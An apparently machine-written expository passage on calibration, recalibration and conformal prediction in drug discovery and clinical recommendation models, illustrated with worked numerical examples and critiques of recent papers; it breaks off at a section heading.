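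Measurement noise sets a minimum width for a believable prediction interval. In 15 assays at a pharmaceutical company, repeated measurements of a control compound had standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.36 logarithmic units, depending on the assay (Svensson, Friesacher and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing uncertainty quantification in drug discovery with censored regression labels*). In the noisiest assay, a 95% interval for the next reading should extend at least 0.7 units either way.

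Many assay results are also limits, such as "less than 5", because the true value was outside the range the assay could measure. In one of the 15 assays, 63% of the results were limits. Svensson and colleagues found that models must be trained on these results to estimate uncertainty reliably. If developers discard them, a model does not learn how weak the weakest compounds are.

### Right order, wrong size

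A model's uncertainty estimates can correctly show which predictions are least reliable and still be wrong about the size of the errors. Suppose the stated standard deviations for three groups of compounds are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the true ones are 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. The ranking is correct, but the model's 95% intervals would contain only about 67% of the measured values.

In *The Metric Picks the Winner*, Bisht and Agarwal (2026) found a milder version of this in a drug-response model that predicts how a compound changes the activity of 12,995 genes in a line of human immune cells. They tested the model on compounds whose chemical cores were absent from the training data, which gave them 42 million predictions to check.

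The correlation between the stated standard deviation and the actual error was 0.33, which is better than it looks because a single error depends partly on chance. If errors follow bell curves whose true standard deviations typically vary by 40% around the average, even exact standard deviations would give a correlation of only 0.44.

Bisht and Agarwal also sorted the predictions into ten groups by stated standard deviation. The average error rose steadily from 0.15 in the most certain group to 0.43 in the least certain, so the stated deviations indicated which predictions were likely to be more accurate. But the intervals were too narrow, since those meant to contain 68% and 95% of the values contained 60% and 89%.

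The researchers corrected this by multiplying every standard deviation by about 1.17. They calculated the factor on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the remaining third, which again contained new chemical cores. Coverage rose to 68.0% and 93.8%.

However, a single factor can't correct every group. In the most certain group, the average stated standard deviation was 0.12, which the correction raises to 0.14. The average error in that group was 0.15, and a correct standard deviation can't be smaller than the average error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the standard deviation should be about 0.19. These predictions were therefore still overconfident after the correction, even though coverage was almost right overall.

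*DTI-GP* (Bolgár, Millinghoffer and Antal, 2026) predicts whether compounds bind to kinases, using features from neural networks and a Gaussian process, a type of model that assigns more uncertainty to less familiar cases. When tested on chemical cores absent from its training data, the model remained overconfident in its high-probability predictions "despite considerable effort", and adding Monte Carlo dropout did not solve the problem. A laboratory would act on these predictions first. The paper's discussion nevertheless describes the probabilities as calibrated and refers to the same reliability diagram that shows the overconfidence.

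The model's uncertainty was still useful for deciding which predictions to discard. Keeping only predictions with a standard deviation below 0.05 raised the average C statistic for each protein from 0.843 to 0.881. However, a laboratory shouldn't base a budget on the stated probabilities.

### Recalibration and its limits

Recalibration adjusts a trained model's probabilities to match outcomes in data the model wasn't trained on. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by a number called the temperature. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and a temperature of 2 replaces them with their square root.

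In the example of 100 patients, a stated probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Taking the square root of those odds gives 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. In the same way, 0.6 becomes 0.55 and 0.2 becomes 0.33. The actual rates were 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, so the ECE falls from 0.11 to about 0.04. Developers should choose the temperature on one set of patients and check the result on another.

Temperature scaling always leaves a probability of 50% unchanged, so it can't correct a model whose probabilities are all too high. Platt scaling fits two numbers instead of one. The first moves probabilities toward or away from 50%, as the temperature does, and the second multiplies all the odds by the same factor.

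Neither method normally changes the order of the predictions, so a model that ranks a bad drug above a good one will normally still do so afterwards. Recalibration also can't separate patients with the same score. Suppose a model gives every patient in two equally large groups a 70% chance of responding, but 90% of one group and 50% of the other respond. The model is calibrated for the groups combined, so recalibration leaves both at 70%.

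The adjustment also depends on which cases the developers set aside. If they use patients or compounds much like those in the training data, they will measure how overconfident the model is on familiar cases, but the model may be much more overconfident on unfamiliar ones.

### Proteins the model has not seen

*Decomposing the Generalization Gap in PROTAC Activity Prediction* (Klamt, Nejdl and Tang, 2026) tested recalibration on proteins left out of the model's training data. PROTACs are drugs that make a cell destroy a target protein, usually by bringing it together with an enzyme that marks proteins for disposal. The team assembled 10,748 measurements for 173 target proteins. For each of 65 proteins, they trained a model on the others and predicted which PROTACs would work on that protein.

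The model gave one group of compounds an average probability of 94% of being active, but only about 65% of them were. Across the 65 proteins, 67% of all the compounds were active, so a chemist who picked compounds at random would have done about as well as one who picked those with the highest probabilities. In the group with the lowest probabilities, the average was 5%, but 29% of the compounds were active.

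Platt scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.150 to 0.031. Temperature scaling helped less and left the ECE above 0.05, the limit Klamt and colleagues use for good calibration. One likely reason is that temperature scaling pulls probabilities towards 50%, while 67% of these compounds were active.

The researchers fitted the Platt scaling to proteins that were in neither the training data nor the test data, so they could measure the model's overconfidence on new proteins before correcting it. If they had used other compounds for proteins in the training data, they would probably have measured less overconfidence and corrected too little.

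The recalibrated probabilities may not help a chemist much. The model's original Brier score was about 0.23, slightly worse than the 0.22 or so from giving every compound the average chance of 67%. Platt scaling should improve the model's score, but a low ECE doesn't show that the new probabilities are much more informative than that average.

The ranking of the predictions was also a problem. The C statistic was 0.65 for all predictions, 0.68 for the half with the most extreme probabilities, and 0.62 for the most extreme 5%. Keeping only the most confident predictions would have made the ranking worse, and recalibration can't reverse this.

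Better accuracy didn't improve calibration either. Retraining the model with five measured compounds for each new protein, and adding predicted properties such as toxicity, raised the average C statistic from 0.67 to 0.71. The expected calibration error (ECE) barely changed, from 0.152 to 0.150.

Some of the overconfidence may come from the measurements. When different laboratories measured the potency of the same compound, their results typically differed by a factor of 3.7. This figure comes from only 28 comparisons, but it suggests that laboratories will sometimes disagree about whether a compound counts as active. A model shouldn't assign a 94% probability to a result that another laboratory might well contradict.

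### When the chemistry changes over time

A company's new compounds usually differ from its earlier ones, because chemists move on to new families of molecules. Friesacher and colleagues studied this shift using the same 15 assays as Svensson and colleagues. They divided each assay's history into five periods, trained on the first three, recalibrated on the fourth and tested on the fifth.

They recalibrated an ensemble of neural networks with Platt scaling and with Venn-ABERS, a more flexible method. At least one of the two methods improved calibration in eight of the 15 assays. In the other seven, recalibration made no difference or made calibration worse. Recalibration generally helped less when the compounds in the last period differed more from those used for recalibration.

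A change in the proportion of active compounds can by itself make recalibrated probabilities wrong. Suppose 40% of compounds are active in the period used for recalibration but only 20% are active later, and nothing else about the active and inactive groups changes. The odds that a compound is active fall to 0.375 times their earlier value, so a compound with a stated probability of 60% would actually have about a 36% chance of being active.

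The proportion of active compounds changed more in assays for particular drug projects than in general tests of properties such as solubility. In the project assays, the ensemble of 25 networks was rarely better calibrated than a single network. The best method in one period was often not the best in the next, so Friesacher and colleagues recommend re-evaluating the models whenever new data arrive.

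### Comparing methods on 22 datasets

Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET*, show how hard it is to say which method gives the best uncertainty estimates. They compared eleven methods on 22 public datasets of drug properties, such as absorption and toxicity, and recalibrated each method on separate compounds. They repeated the comparison with ten splits of the data, which required more than 1.8 million model fits.

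An ensemble of networks with Monte Carlo dropout had the best average rank for both the Brier score and the interval score. But on the Brier score, the researchers could confidently rule out only two of the other ten methods as the best. With one test set and one random starting point for the networks, they would have ranked the same method first on the Brier score only 20.4% of the time. Many published comparisons use a single test set, so their rankings may depend heavily on which compounds were in it.

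In the interval results, a method with accurate predictions and a fixed margin of error did better than most of the methods that estimated a separate margin for each compound. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, produced only best guesses, so the researchers assigned all its predictions for a dataset the same interval width on the scale used for training. It still had the third-best average rank of the eleven methods, 3.56 compared with 2.67 for the leader.

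However, the interval score also rewards accurate predictions, so this doesn't show that separate margins are worthless. One neural network's average rank improved from 10.33 with a fixed margin to 5.67 with Monte Carlo dropout, which gave each compound its own margin. This is better evidence for separate margins because the underlying network was the same, although dropout also slightly changes the predictions.

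### A calibrated drug recommender?

Clinical recommenders have an extra difficulty because one patient may need many drugs. *HADRec* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a patient's diagnoses, procedures and earlier prescriptions to recommend drugs in intensive care. It gives a probability for each of 110 drug classes. On MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records, it had an ECE of 0.09 and a Brier score of 0.12, compared with 0.04 and 0.06 on the newer MIMIC-IV. Wang and colleagues call the system well calibrated and say that an ECE below 0.10 is often considered acceptable. The MIMIC-III result would not meet Klamt and colleagues' limit of 0.05.

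These figures pool every combination of patient and drug class, and most are easy. The average MIMIC-III patient received about 20 of the 110 classes. A system that was exactly right about the other 90 but overstated the probability of each of those 20 by 20 percentage points would have an ECE of only about 0.04.

Wang and colleagues also report, at different cutoffs, how many of the prescribed drugs HADRec found on average and how many of its recommendations were correct. Those averages are enough to reconstruct a rough reliability table for MIMIC-III.

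| Stated probability | Drug classes per patient | Share that doctors prescribed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 72 | 2% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 15 | 19% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 7 | 41% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 5 | 58% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 6 | 82% |
| Above 0.9 | 6 | 87% |

About two-thirds of the combinations are drugs to which HADRec gave a very low probability, so easy cases dominate the pooled figures. But the middle rows also look well calibrated, and only the group with stated probabilities above 0.9 shows clear overconfidence. The reported ECE of 0.09 is larger than the gaps in the table would suggest. Either the reconstruction distorts the table by treating averages over visits as totals, or Wang and colleagues calculated the ECE differently.

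The Brier scores are less impressive. Giving every drug class the same 18% chance would score about 0.15 on MIMIC-III, so HADRec's 0.12 is an improvement. A better comparison is a model that ignores the patient and predicts each class at the rate doctors prescribe it. In an invented example where doctors give each of 20 classes to 60% of patients and each of the other 90 to about 8%, that model would score 0.11, which is better than HADRec. A score of 0.12 could therefore come largely from how common each drug class is.

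The lower Brier score on MIMIC-IV isn't good evidence of better probabilities either. HADRec recommended about 14 drug classes per patient there, compared with 21 on MIMIC-III. If doctors also prescribed fewer of the available classes, the Brier score would tend to fall even if the model hadn't improved. HADRec's recommendations were less accurate on MIMIC-IV.

A pooled check can also hide errors that cancel out. If HADRec overstated the need for one blood thinner and understated the need for another by the same amount, the pooled table might look perfect. A hospital would need to check each important drug separately, but rarely used drugs might have too few cases for a reliable check.

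HADRec learns from what doctors prescribed, so even if it were perfectly calibrated, a 90% prediction would mean that 90% of similar patients received the drug, rather than that the drug would help 90% of them. If doctors overuse a drug, a perfectly calibrated model will recommend it with high confidence.

### Confidence from language models

When someone asks a language model how sure it is, it generates a reply such as "90%" the same way it generates any other text. Researchers can also use the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, or ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. All three measures need the same check as any other stated probability. If a model always reports 90% confidence on clinical questions and gets 70% of them right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20. Recalibration could change every 90% to 70%, but because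 every answer would still have the same confidence, a doctor couldn't use it to tell which answers to distrust.

*Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared eight uncertainty signals on recommendations of news, books, films and businesses. In each of 4,000 cases, a language model ranked 20 items, and the researchers checked whether the signals could identify the rankings that left the right item out of the top ten.

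The ranking of the eight signals changed when the researchers switched language models on the same cases. One of the most successful signals was the total probability the model gave to its top ten items, but its advantage was smaller when the right item was unpopular.

The recommendations themselves were often poor. One of the two models repeated or reversed the order of the items in the prompt in 46% of its rankings. Both models were small, and none of the tasks was medical, so the study can't show how well a current clinical system judges its own answers. But it gives hospitals a reason to repeat their checks whenever a supplier changes the underlying language model.

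### When false assurance is worse than none

Stated uncertainties are so often overconfident that a critic could reasonably prefer to leave them out. Whether leaving them out would be safer depends largely on what people would do without them.

In the earlier dosing example, the dose the patient needs has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, and too much is nine times as harmful as too little. Suppose the recommender reports a standard deviation of 7.5, half the true value.

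| What the doctor relies on | Dose | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The best guess alone | 50 | 59.8 |
| The overconfident standard deviation | 40.4 | 33.3 |
| The correct standard deviation | 30.8 | 26.3 |
| A cautious standard dose | 30 | 26.4 |

A doctor who would otherwise give the best-guess dose does much better with the overconfident estimate, because treating a best guess as exact is even more overconfident. The critic is right only about the doctor who would otherwise start with a dose of 30. That doctor does worse, because the estimate leads them to give more.

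The estimate at least gives this doctor some information, since the patient does need a dose below 50, but the PROTAC model's highest probabilities contained almost none before recalibration. Suppose a confirmatory test costs 1 unit and developing an inactive compound costs 10, so the test is worthwhile if the chance of inactivity is above 10%. A chemist who knew only that 67% of compounds are active would run the test, but one who believed the model's 94% would skip it and face an expected loss of about 3.5 units instead of 1.

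An incorrect probability does no harm if it leads to the same decision as the correct one. If the chemist's test cost only half a unit, it would be worth running whenever the chance of inactivity was above 5%. The chemist would then run it even if the stated chance of activity were 94%, because that leaves a 6% chance of inactivity.

The harm also depends on how soon someone notices the error. A laboratory that tests a shortlist will soon find that many of its "94%" compounds are inactive, and can stop trusting the number. Errors that lead people to skip a test or withhold a treatment, such as a falsely low probability of off-target binding, can go unnoticed much longer.

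The objection is therefore strongest when people who would otherwise be cautious trust an overconfident estimate and skip the check that would have revealed the error. This is most likely with unfamiliar patients and compounds, where doctors and chemists have good reason to be careful and a model's calibration is hardest to verify.

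## Recommending a set of options with a controlled error rate

A hospital that doesn't trust a model's probabilities can still use the model to build prediction sets with a chosen error rate, usually through conformal prediction. This method measures how wrong the model was on past cases and makes the sets large enough to allow for errors of that size, so a poor model produces large sets. The cautious policy for reading chest X-rays described earlier used such sets.

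### Split conformal prediction

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs calibration cases that have known answers and were not used to train the model. Suppose a hospital has 99 such patients and wants sets that miss the right diagnosis 10% of the time.

1. Run the trained model on each calibration patient and note the probability it gives to the patient's true diagnosis.
2. Subtract that probability from 1 to get a score, which is higher when the model did worse. A true diagnosis with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.1.
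3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff.
4. For a new patient, subtract the probability of each possible diagnosis from 1, and put every diagnosis that scores at or below the cutoff in the set.

If the cutoff is 0.85, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. A patient with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04 gets a set of two diagnoses, and a patient with one diagnosis at 0.95 gets a set of one.

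The new patient's true diagnosis also has a score, still unknown, which makes 100 in all. If the new patient is no different from the others, that score is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. With n calibration cases and an error rate of α, the cutoff is the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

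The guarantee depends on the old and new cases being exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 patients is equally likely. The model doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated, and the errors don't have to follow a bell curve. But if the hospital calibrates on last year's patients and then buys a different scanner or starts receiving sicker patients, the guarantee no longer holds.

For a numerical prediction, the score is the size of the error. If the 90th smallest of 99 errors is 0.8 pKd units, a prediction of 7 gets an interval from 6.2 to 7.8, and every other compound gets an interval of the same width. To give uncertain compounds wider intervals, a laboratory can divide each error by the model's predicted standard deviation before sorting. If the cutoff is 2, the interval extends 0.6 on each side of the prediction for a compound with a predicted deviation of 0.3, and 1.2 for a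 compound with a predicted deviation of 0.6. If all the predicted deviations are half what they should be, the cutoff doubles and the intervals stay the same.

### A wrong HER2 label

In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness*, Hu, Tripodi and colleagues (2026) applied split conformal prediction to US cancer records, with 1,000 calibration cases and a 10% error rate. One of their models used tissue images to sort breast tumours into four subtypes.

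For one patient, the model gave a probability of 0.368 to a subtype with low levels of HER2, a protein that some cancer drugs target, and 0.364 to a HER2-negative subtype. The tumour was HER2-negative. A recommender that showed only the top answer would have been wrong, and could have led a doctor to prescribe a drug meant for tumours with some HER2. The prediction set contained every subtype with a probability of at least 0.14, which is one minus the cutoff of 0.860. These were HER2-low, HER2-negative and "indeterminate". A doctor who saw all three would have good reason to order another HER2 test before choosing a drug.

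Showing the top two probabilities would have given much the same warning, but the set has the advantage of a known error rate. Sets from this type of model contained the true subtype for 91% of test patients, although the model's top answer was right for only 59%.

Hu and colleagues also report a "rescue rate", the share of wrong top answers for which the set still contained the right one. For breast cancer subtypes, it averaged 73% across their models. This figure follows from the accuracy and the coverage. The top answer was wrong for 35.9% of patients and the set missed the true subtype for 9.8%, so the top answer was wrong but the set contained the right one for 26.1% of patients, which is 73% of the errors. A high rescue rate can therefore reflect poor accuracy, because a less accurate model with the same coverage would have a higher one. For the location of lung tumours, the models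 were right less than half the time and the rescue rates were 85% and 87%.

### Limiting the loss from missed drugs

A hospital patient may take fifteen drugs at once, and a set that nearly always contained all fifteen would be very long. Risk control extends conformal prediction by limiting an average loss instead of the chance that the set misses anything. The loss can be any number from 0 to 1 that never rises when the set grows, such as the share of a patient's drugs that the set leaves out. If a patient takes four drugs and the set leaves out one, the loss is 0.25.

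With 99 calibration patients and a tolerance of 10%, the hospital looks for the smallest sets for which

(total loss + 1) / 100 ≤ 0.10.

The total loss can therefore be at most 9. The extra 1 accounts for the new patient, whose loss could be as high as 1. If each patient has one right answer, every loss is 0 or 1, and the rule allows at most nine misses among the 99 patients. This gives the same cutoff as split conformal prediction.

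Gu and colleagues use risk control to recommend a set of drugs. The loss depends on how far the closest drug in the set is from the drug the patient received. They measure distance with the World Health Organization's drug classification, which divides drugs into broad groups and then narrower ones. If a patient received metformin, a diabetes drug, the losses would be as follows.

| Closest match in the set | Loss |
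|---|---|
| Metformin's own chemical class | 0 |
| Another non-insulin drug that lowers blood glucose | 0.25 |
| Insulin | 0.5 |
| A drug for constipation (same broad group) | 0.75 |
| A vaccine | 1 |

A patient's severity is the average loss over all their drugs. The team tested the method on MIMIC-IV hospital records, using 300 drug classes and 3,826 calibration patients.

| Tolerance | Measured severity | Average drug classes in set | Share of set that doctors prescribed | Share of prescribed classes in set |
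|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.122 | 28.5 | 32% | 81% |
| 0.25 | 0.244 | 16.4 | 44% | 66% |
| 0.35 | 0.347 | 11.7 | 52% | 55% |

Severity stayed just below the tolerance each time. Meeting the strictest tolerance required more than 28 drug classes per patient, and doctors had prescribed less than a third of them. Another version of the method averages only the worst-matched quarter of each patient's drugs, so that many good matches can't offset a few bad misses. At a tolerance of 0.125, its sets contained 63 classes on average, of which doctors had prescribed 17%.

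The method sets the length of the list but doesn't improve its contents. When Gu and colleagues gave every patient the 16 highest-scoring classes, severity was 0.221, lower than the 0.244 for calibrated sets of about the same average size, though the calibrated sets contained a slightly higher share of prescribed drugs (44% compared with 41%). Controlling the plain share of missed drugs, with the target matched for set size, produced the same sets as controlling severity. The drug classification therefore changes what a tolerance of 0.25 means, which may help a hospital choose a tolerance, but it doesn't change which drugs rank highest. The same calibration could also set the length of an ordinary top-ranked list.

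As in the HADRec study, the "correct" drugs are the ones doctors prescribed, whether or not they worked. The loss also counts only omissions, so adding a dangerous drug to the set does not increase it. For a patient with a penicillin allergy, a second penicillin might be a serious mistake even if it is a close match in the classification. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that more research is needed on how well their measure reflects clinical harm.

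### Overall coverage and subgroup coverage

The 90% guarantee is an average over all patients, so sets, like intervals, can have poor coverage for some groups. For example, if the sets contain the right answer for only 33% of the rarest 5% of patients and for 93% of the rest, overall coverage is still 90% (0.05 × 0.33 + 0.95 × 0.93).

The simplest remedy is to calibrate each group separately. With a 10% error rate, a group needs at least nine calibration cases, because with fewer the set has to include every option. With exactly nine, the cutoff is the largest score. Separate calibration also protects only the groups that have been defined.

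In drug discovery, the natural groups are individual drugs and proteins. *Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty Estimation in Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Rakhshaninejad, Jürgens and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of setting the cutoff on KIBA's 118,036 measurements for 2,068 compounds and 229 kinases. The marginal method used the same cutoff for every drug-protein pair. The group method used separate cutoffs for each drug and protein where it had enough data. Three other methods pooled measurements from similar drugs and proteins. One of these grouped drugs with similar patterns of model error, and did the same for proteins. The team then measured how far the coverage for each drug and protein was from the target level.

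The group method had the smallest gaps for new drugs paired with familiar proteins. KIBA has about 500 measurements per protein but fewer than 60 per drug, so a cutoff for a familiar protein is based on plenty of data. Clustering by error pattern did best, and gave the narrowest intervals, when the test pairs were a random sample and when both the drug and the protein were new.

The comparison probably favors clustering, because Rakhshaninejad and colleagues tried 33 settings for it and reported the one with the smallest gaps, apparently on the same test data. They did not tune the marginal and group methods this way. None of the methods reached its target coverage for new drugs at the 90% and 95% levels. The researchers suggest this is partly due to the particular test set they used. Another possible reason is that a model tends to make related errors on pairs that share a drug, so thousands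 of calibration pairs from about 500 drugs provide much less information than thousands of independent pairs.

Rakhshaninejad and colleagues cite proofs that, without strong assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee coverage for every exact combination of characteristics and still produce useful sets.

Adapting intervals to each patient can even make coverage less equal. *CASCADE Conformal Prediction* (Diaz-Rincon, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied medication for Parkinson's disease in 631 hospital admissions. One model predicts whether a patient's medication needs to change, and another predicts by how much. The method widens the interval for the size of the change when the first model's prediction is uncertain, and narrows it when that prediction is confident. If the uncertainty is half the average, the interval is 0.65 times the method's standard width, and if it is twice the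 average, 1.7 times.

The table compares this method with ordinary split conformal prediction at a target coverage of 80%. The researchers divided the patients into thirds by the first model's uncertainty.

| Uncertainty | Ordinary coverage | Ordinary width | Adaptive coverage | Adaptive width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 81.1% | 0.113 | 69.7% | 0.069 |
| Medium | 86.5% | 0.113 | 82.0% | 0.100 |
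| High | 85.4% | 0.113 | 91.7% | 0.292 |

Diaz-Rincon and colleagues emphasise that intervals for the most confident third of predictions were 38.9% narrower. But those intervals missed the actual change 30% of the time instead of 20%, and these are the predictions a neurologist would be most inclined to trust. Overall coverage was 80.1%, so the usual check would not have revealed the problem.

The ordinary intervals met the target in all three groups, were narrower on average (0.113 compared with 0.148), and had a better interval score. The researchers consider the trade-off worthwhile because doctors can use the wide intervals to identify difficult patients. Yet when they calibrated the three groups separately, the intervals still varied with uncertainty, overall coverage was 86.5%, and the average width was only 0.118. The main results also include only patients whose medication changed,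 and a neurologist would not know in advance which patients those would be.

### Shortlists with few false hits

Choosing the top of a ranked list creates another subgroup with poor coverage. *Confidence on the Focal*, a 2024 paper on drug-target prediction, finds that ordinary conformal intervals are overconfident for the pairs with the highest predicted affinity and underconfident for those with the lowest. A laboratory buys compounds from the top of the list, so it relies on the overconfident intervals.

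Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, give an example from a screen for compounds active against HIV, in which only 3% of the molecules were active. They built prediction sets with 90% coverage and selected every molecule whose set contained only "active", but about 80% of the selected molecules were inactive.

When active molecules are rare, most of the selected molecules can be false hits even at 90% coverage. Only 30 of the 1,000 molecules in this test were active, while 90% coverage allows 100 errors. Each set contained either "active" alone or both answers, so every error was an inactive molecule labelled active. Even if the model had labelled all 30 active molecules correctly, 100 of the 130 selected molecules, or 77%, would have been false hits. At 99% coverage, more than 35% of the selected molecules were still false hits.

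Jin and Candès propose conformal selection, which controls the false discovery rate, the average share of false hits on the shortlist. Suppose a laboratory uses a simple version with 999 calibration compounds and 1,000 new ones, and will accept 20% false hits. For each possible shortlist, it counts the inactive calibration compounds that scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring compound on the list. This count is roughly the number of inactive compounds to expect on that shortlist. The laboratory adds 1 to the count, divides by the length of the list, and chooses the longest list for which the result is at most 20%.

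| Length of shortlist | Inactive calibration compounds scoring as high | (Count + 1) / length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20% |
| 20 | 2 | 15% |
| 30 | 6 | 23% |
| 50 | 14 | 30% |

If every list longer than 20 fails, the laboratory tests the top 20. Conformal selection helps the laboratory decide how far down the model's ranking to test, but it doesn't change the ranking, so it can't find a good compound that the model ranks low. On the HIV data, the share of false selections closely matched chosen error rates between 11% and 30%.

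That match is an average over 100 random splits of the data, and a single shortlist can be much worse. A method that produced four perfect shortlists and one with only false hits would have a false discovery rate of 20%. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) therefore develops bounds on the share of false hits in the particular shortlist a laboratory has.

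The compounds a laboratory has already tested also often differ from those in the library it wants to search. *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) points out that early experiments usually cover a highly selective group of compounds, which can invalidate the error-rate guarantee. One remedy is to give more weight to calibration compounds that resemble those in the new library, but this requires first working out how the two collections differ.

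Even a change in the share of active compounds can push the error rate above its target. According to *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026), a standard version of the method keeps its guarantee if inactive compounds have similar scores in both collections and are at least as common in the calibration data as in the new library. But chemists tend to test promising compounds, so inactive ones are probably less common in the calibration data. If they make up 50% of the calibration data but 97% of the new library, nearly twice as many will reach the shortlist as estimated from the calibration data. A 20% target could then produce about 39% false hits. Like the HIV example, the paper tests its procedures on existing data, in this case measurements of how well compounds dissolve.

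Drugs also need several properties at once, such as strong binding and good solubility. *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* (2025) shows that making a controlled shortlist for each property and keeping only the compounds on every list doesn't preserve the error rate. Suppose the binding and solubility lists each have 100 compounds, 20 of which lack the required property, and 40 compounds appear on both lists. If those 40 are the 20 that don't bind and the 20 that don't dissolve, every compound on the combined list is a failure. The paper proposes a method that controls the error rate for all the conditions together.

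### SAFER and the meaning of a false discovery

*SAFER* (Shen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal selection to sequences of treatment for sepsis. For each four-hour window, its recommender uses a patient's measurements and clinical notes to choose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. For patients who survived, the treatment doctors gave was among the top three recommendations about 85% of the time in one database and 87% in another.

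The records don't show whether a patient who died received the wrong treatment or the right one that still failed. SAFER therefore considers survivors' treatments reliable and those of patients who died doubtful. It trains a second network only on survivors and measures each patient's uncertainty by how much the two networks' recommendations differ. It then uses conformal selection to choose patients whose uncertainty is below a cutoff.

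In SAFER, the method of Shen and colleagues, a false discovery is a selected patient whose uncertainty score is above the cutoff. The guarantee therefore limits how often the two networks disagree, but does not directly limit how often the treatment is wrong. If both networks confidently recommend the same harmful dose, the score is low and the recommendation counts as a success. Shen and colleagues nevertheless write that clinicians can trust that the expected share of incorrect recommendations "remains safely bounded". SAFER can also calculate the score for a new patient from the two networks' outputs, so it is unclear why it needs a statistical method to predict whether the score is above the cutoff.

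The cutoff has a large effect, and the researchers acknowledge that no accepted standard exists. With the strictest cutoff they tried, SAFER selected almost no eligible patients until they allowed a false discovery rate of about 70%. They report that SAFER had the largest estimated reduction in deaths of the models they compared, but that estimate depends on what would have happened under treatments the patients never received.

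To control the share of harmful treatments, researchers would need calibration patients for whom they knew whether the recommended treatment was harmful, and hospital records rarely show this.

### One calibration, many patients

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, object to promoting conformal prediction on the grounds that its guarantee holds with any number of calibration cases. The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as patients. A hospital will probably calibrate once and use the same cutoff for thousands of patients. If its calibration cases happened to be easy, all those patients will get sets that are too small.

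The team trained a model to recognise nine types of tissue in images of the colon, then calibrated it many times with a target coverage of 90%. When they used only ten calibration cases, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%.

Simple probability gives almost the same figure. With ten cases, the cutoff is the largest of the ten scores. Coverage falls below 85% if all ten come from the lowest 85% of scores, and the probability of that is 0.85¹⁰, or 20%. With 99 cases, the chance of coverage below 85% is about 6%. With 1,000, the number Hu and colleagues used, coverage will nearly always be between 88% and 92%.

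Risk control has the same weakness. When Gu and colleagues recalibrated their drug recommender on random groups of 100 patients, severity exceeded the tolerance of 0.25 in 28% of trials. Most of the excesses were small, and the middle 95% of severity values fell between 0.203 and 0.275.

The critique is right about small calibration sets, but hospitals can collect a few hundred more cases or use a more conservative cutoff. Collecting more cases is easy for common conditions but may be impossible for rare ones. If a hospital with 99 cases sets the cutoff at the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, about 97% of calibrations will give coverage of at least 90%. The sets will be larger, because average coverage rises to 95%. With only ten cases, even using the largest score as the cutoff would leave a 35% chance of coverage below 90%.

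Kladny and colleagues accept that their argument does not generally apply to some related methods. One is Learn then Test, which Angelopoulos and colleagues use to control the share of poor items in a recommender's list. It adds a safety margin to the average error on the calibration data, so that after a single calibration the true error rate exceeds the target with only a small, chosen probability. In its simplest form, the margin for n cases and a 10% chance of failure is

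√(ln 10 / 2n).

This margin is 0.034 for 1,000 cases but 0.108 for 99, so a hospital with 99 cases could not certify an error rate of at most 10% this way even if its recommender had made no mistakes on them. Other formulas give smaller margins. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on web searches, where data are plentiful.

A hospital could also recalibrate often with new patients, but Kladny and colleagues consider this infeasible in clinical practice. The other replies depend on future patients resembling the calibration cases, and a larger sample from the wrong population doesn't help. Gu and colleagues say their guarantee does not extend to later years or other hospitals.

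### When a set is too large to help

As with intervals, good coverage alone doesn't make a set useful. The set also has to rule something out.

The models of Hu and colleagues classified lung tumours as being in the upper lobe, the lower lobe or an unspecified part of the lung. Their sets contained about 2.5 of these three options on average, and only 1% to 3% of patients got a set with a single option. A set containing all three tells a doctor that the model is uncertain, but doesn't help locate the tumour.

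Predictions for pairs of a new drug and a new protein have a similar problem. In the study by Rakhshaninejad and colleagues, the model explained only 15% of the variation in binding for these pairs, compared with 57% for random pairs. Its typical error on the new pairs was therefore only about 8% smaller than if it had predicted the average every time. An interval with the right coverage would be nearly as wide as one calculated without any information about the drug or the protein.

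Whether a set has too many options depends on what the doctor would do about each one. If a set contains four bacteria and the same antibiotic kills all of them, the doctor can prescribe it without knowing which one is responsible. A set of two diagnoses may leave the decision open if one requires surgery and the other would make surgery dangerous. The list of 63 drug classes is too long to serve as a recommendation, although software could use it in the background to flag a prescription outside it.

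A hospital can shrink the sets by accepting more errors. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the average set for breast cancer subtypes had about 2.6 of the four options at 95% coverage, 2.0 at 90% and 1.5 at 80%. At 80% coverage, however, the set omits the true subtype for one patient in five. The lung sets still contained more than two of the three options at 80% coverage. Making the lung sets much smaller without accepting more errors would take a better model or another measurement, such as a scan that shows where the tumour is.

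## Withholding a recommendation and passing the case on

A prediction set that contains every option effectively gives no answer. A recommender can also defer explicitly, by withholding its recommendation and passing the case to a person or to a further test.

### Counting the errors

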